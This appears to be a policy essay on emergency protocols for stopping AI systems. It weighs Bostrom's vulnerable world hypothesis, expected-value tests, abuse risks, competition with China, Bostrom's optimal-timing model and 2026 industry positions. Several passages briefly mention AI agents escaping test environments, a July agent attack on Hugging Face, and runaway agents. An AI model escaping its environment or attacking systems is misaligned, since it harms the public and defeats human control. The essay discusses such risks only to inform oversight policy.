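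Nick Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably settle conflicts between states over vital interests, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

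AI could create such a vulnerability by helping individuals make weapons. It could also do so through a race in which a developer has to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. Bostrom mentions this second case.

Bostrom describes two drastic general remedies. The first, aimed at individuals, is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers intervene. At $140 a person each year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. The second, aimed at destructive competition between states, is a global authority able to impose its decisions on any country. Bostrom doesn't recommend either outright. He treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question and warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad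 ideology might never let anyone try an alternative.

Bostrom argues that waiting for proof is unwise. A surveillance system takes years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. During the Cold War, all sides accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. One answer is to build the surveillance capacity early and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is risky even if nobody intends to use it.

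A protocol based on computing power would need far less surveillance than the Panopticon. Restricting materials works when they are scarce, and at present AI chips are more like enriched uranium than glass. Inspectors can watch factories and large data centres without watching what people do at home. This advantage shrinks as better methods let developers train dangerous models on fewer chips. Waiting therefore makes the protocol more intrusive as well as more expensive, and someone who supports today's version could reasonably oppose the one that governments would need in ten years.

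In a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson says he has seen no data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. The July attack on Hugging Face is relevant but doesn't settle the question, since the agents did limited harm and one incident doesn't establish a trend. Hanson also worries that reasoning from very unlikely but extreme cases leads to bad policy, as lawyers say it leads to bad law. That objection is harder to answer without numbers.

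### An expected-value test

Suppose a stop would cost $10 billion and lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by one in a million. The expected benefit is:

8 billion × 0.000001 = 8,000 lives

US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh safety rules. At that value, the 8,000 expected lives saved are worth $80 billion, eight times the stop's $10 billion cost. If the reduction in risk were a tenth as large, the stop would save 800 expected lives, worth $8 billion, which is less than it costs. The stop breaks even if it reduces the risk by about one in 8 million.

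The probability in this test is how much the stop reduces the danger, averaged over every alarm that would trigger it, including false ones. An Anthropic researcher who resigned in September put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10%, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. If he is right, a $10 billion stop has to remove only one part in 800,000 of that danger to pay for itself. But a stop that merely moves the work to another laboratory removes none of the danger, however large it is.

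### When nobody can measure the probability

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a one-in-a-million reduction in risk. Suppose one expert estimates the reduction at one in 100,000 and another at one in 100 million. The stop is worth $800 billion by the first estimate and $0.8 billion by the second. The average is about $400 billion, so the stop passes easily. It would still pass if officials gave the first estimate a weight of just 2%, so under this method the most alarming estimate nearly always determines the result.

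Critics say that if a tiny chance of vast harm is enough to justify restricting AI, a government could justify any restriction it liked. Philosophers call an extreme form of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so enormous that even a minute chance of getting it seems to justify handing the wallet over.

The strongest objection to stopping AI systems over a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe is that the stop could also cause a catastrophe. It might disable the AI that defends a power grid, or alarm a rival that has nuclear weapons. If the chance of that is also about one in a million, the two risks roughly cancel out, and nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to say which is larger. Before they act, officials should therefore require a specific account of how the harm would happen and some evidence that the first steps are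 under way, such as agents that have already left their test environment.

The test above counts only people now alive. If it included every future generation, almost any positive probability would be large enough to justify a stop, and the test would no longer separate good stops from bad ones. Leaving out future generations understates the harm of extinction, but a protocol that passes without them has a stronger justification.

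### Abuse by governments and dominant firms

Thierer told Reason that any mandated kill switch over information technology would be "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". He also sees problems under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Congress considered an "internet kill switch" for severe emergencies in 2010 and abandoned it, partly because central control could threaten speech and create a single point of failure. The concern about speech applies strongly to chatbots, which millions of people use to find information. A government could suspend one shortly before an election by claiming that its political answers are a security risk.

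Supporters can reply that governments without a lawful emergency procedure will improvise, as the Commerce Department did in June with export controls that courts could barely review. Bostrom similarly argues that a careful surveillance system designed in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one designed in a panic. The reply holds only if the new procedure replaces the improvised powers, because a government that keeps both has just gained another way to stop a model.

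Firms could also abuse a protocol, since a limit on the speed of progress helps whoever is ahead when it begins. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some readers took Amodei's call for a slowdown as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market flotation.

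A trigger tied to dangerous capabilities is fairer in this respect, since the leading company's models will usually reach it first. The leader may still benefit later, once it has built safeguards that a smaller rival can't afford. Governments could reduce that advantage by making successful safeguards available to everyone.

### False safety and lost innovation

Thierer told Reason that a legal minimum could become "a sort of false baseline of safety". But it would also raise standards at companies that would otherwise do less. Whether the baseline is false depends mostly on whether anyone tests it. A company can repair a shutdown control that fails in a drill, but an untested one could be worse than none, because hospitals and officials may have made plans that rely on it.

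His example of lost innovation is the commercial drone. The United States required years of approvals and paperwork, while China was more permissive and now dominates the market. He says drones deliver blood to remote villages in parts of Africa, a use that American law forbids.

Those drone rules required permission before anyone could fly. An emergency protocol leaves products on sale until a trigger occurs, so its direct cost is much lower. A company with a 1% chance each year of a 45-day suspension would lose on average about 0.12% of its annual revenue, though customers who leave during a suspension may not come back. The drone rules are much more like a standing limit on training, because developers would need approval for runs that have caused no harm.

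### Advantage to rivals

A developer that stops may fall behind others that don't. Thierer points out that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, and Britain's government rejected a national switch on similar grounds. Even Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants restrictions on chip exports, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs.

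This matters more the longer the stop lasts. The treaty drafters estimated in 2025 that America led by about six months. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September would have used up about 6% of that lead even if every American company had stopped. A halt of several years, many times longer than the lead, would use up all of it.

Whatever its rivals do, a country also benefits from being able to stop its own AI systems. Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, makes a similar point about armies, arguing that one whose automated weapons can escalate without permission endangers itself first. A country that can't switch off its own runaway agents also endangers itself first. The benefit of a long pause in training, which Amir considers unrealistic, does depend on what rivals do.

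The philosopher Toby Ord is more hopeful about a long pause. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarises his view that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. People now have to extrapolate to see the danger, but closer to the threshold they could see it in what existing systems can do. This assumes that progress stays gradual. If AI systems start to improve themselves quickly, the first laboratory to reach that point could gain a lead worth many years of progress, and the pressure to race would grow just when an agreement was most urgent.

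### The cost of delay to people alive now

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that advanced AI might help to cure. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when:

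(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The result concerns average life expectancy under generous assumptions about medicine, and most people would refuse such a gamble. Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait if safety work keeps reducing the risk. Let p be the risk of catastrophe today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). The best waiting time is:

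t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching immediately. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk if launched today | Safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

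Long waits make sense mainly when the risk is high and safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. If progress is very slow (left-hand column), the deaths that occur during the wait outweigh the small gain in safety, while a long wait adds little if progress is very fast (right-hand column), because safety work soon removes most of the danger.

On this view, delaying a successful superintelligence by one day would lead to up to 170,000 deaths, or one person in 47,000. An 11-day delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about one in 4,300 to be worthwhile, far more than one in 8 million. But this assumes that the new medicine would save everyone from the first day and that the pause would delay it by the full 11 days. Freezing an evaluation or suspending one escaped agent would hardly delay superintelligence, so deaths from delay are a weak objection to an emergency stop,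 though a serious one to a moratorium lasting decades.

The calculation also ignores anyone not yet born. Bostrom notes that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong expects people to cite the calculation as a case for acceleration while ignoring its limits. The reply there is that concern for people now alive may be part of a sound ethical view and so deserves separate study.

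Bostrom's conclusion is more favourable to emergency protocols than one might expect from his 97% figure. He expects safety research to speed up once a very capable system exists, because researchers can then examine it. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. That plan requires a way to pause that works at this late stage. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, since it ends when a competitor catches up. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, he thinks both might suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres are idle.

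He also lists ways a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early could make people less willing to pause when it matters. An exemption for national security could move AI into the military, with less public oversight. A ban could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Compute overhang could also make the restart dangerous. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

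### Who wanted what in 2026

More people in the industry agreed on having the option to slow down than on using it. On 28 July, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (The Next Web) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers thought society might need "the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) says that senior executives signed the letter, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) says that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

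Amodei, who had signed, went further in September and wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordination between governments. The Indian Express reports that Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work, and none of the three asked for a halt.

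Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model by itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried in November. VOA reports that Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, and urged researchers to leave the "default path".

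In late November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. If the talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thought Amodei must believe that careful work can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would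 justify Anthropic's strategy.

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute went further than asking for a slowdown and called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Because signatories choose themselves, their number is weak evidence of what the public as a whole thinks. US Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for an urgent pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

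President Trump told the November summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said that people had to watch it and be careful. His position would rule out an international limit on training, though it might be compatible with a rarely used emergency power. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, as Alberto quotes it, attacked Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to curb China's development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Beijing had reason to read it that way, since the plan included chip restrictions against China. Xi's own call for cooperation on safety suggests that China might be more receptive to a proposal without such restrictions.

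### Safeguards against abuse

Many critics fear that the two governments whose agreement matters most would misuse a power to stop AI. Four safeguards could lower that risk, but each would make the protocol slower or weaker.

The power to order a shutdown could be split, with one agency confirming the evidence and another issuing the order. Bostrom suggests a similar design for surveillance, in which several independent parties must give permission before it operates and each official sees only the information a decision requires. The parties have to be independent of each other, and two officials whom the same president can dismiss are not. The AI Kill Switch Act is weak on this point because it leaves the decision to one Secretary.

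A sunset clause, which ends an order unless someone renews it, guards against a temporary pause that never ends. Bostrom describes how this could happen if each generation of leaders prefers to wait a little longer, and he worries about it most where one dominant actor or an international body controls the timing. Renewal could become routine, so each renewal should require new evidence, as the FRONTIER Act would for its final orders.

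A court can review an emergency order within days, while the order stays in force, but it can't usefully do so in the first hour of an attack. A judge with security clearance could see the secret evidence. If the government had to compensate companies it wrongly shut down, officials would have another reason to be careful, though too much compensation could make them hesitate in a real emergency.

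The law can limit emergency orders to particular dangers, such as an agent attacking other computers, and forbid any order based on a model's opinions. The vulnerable world argument supports no more than this, since Bostrom applies it only to acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. Narrow rules will miss some unforeseen emergencies. A legislature could allow orders lasting perhaps 72 hours for those, and require its own vote for anything longer.
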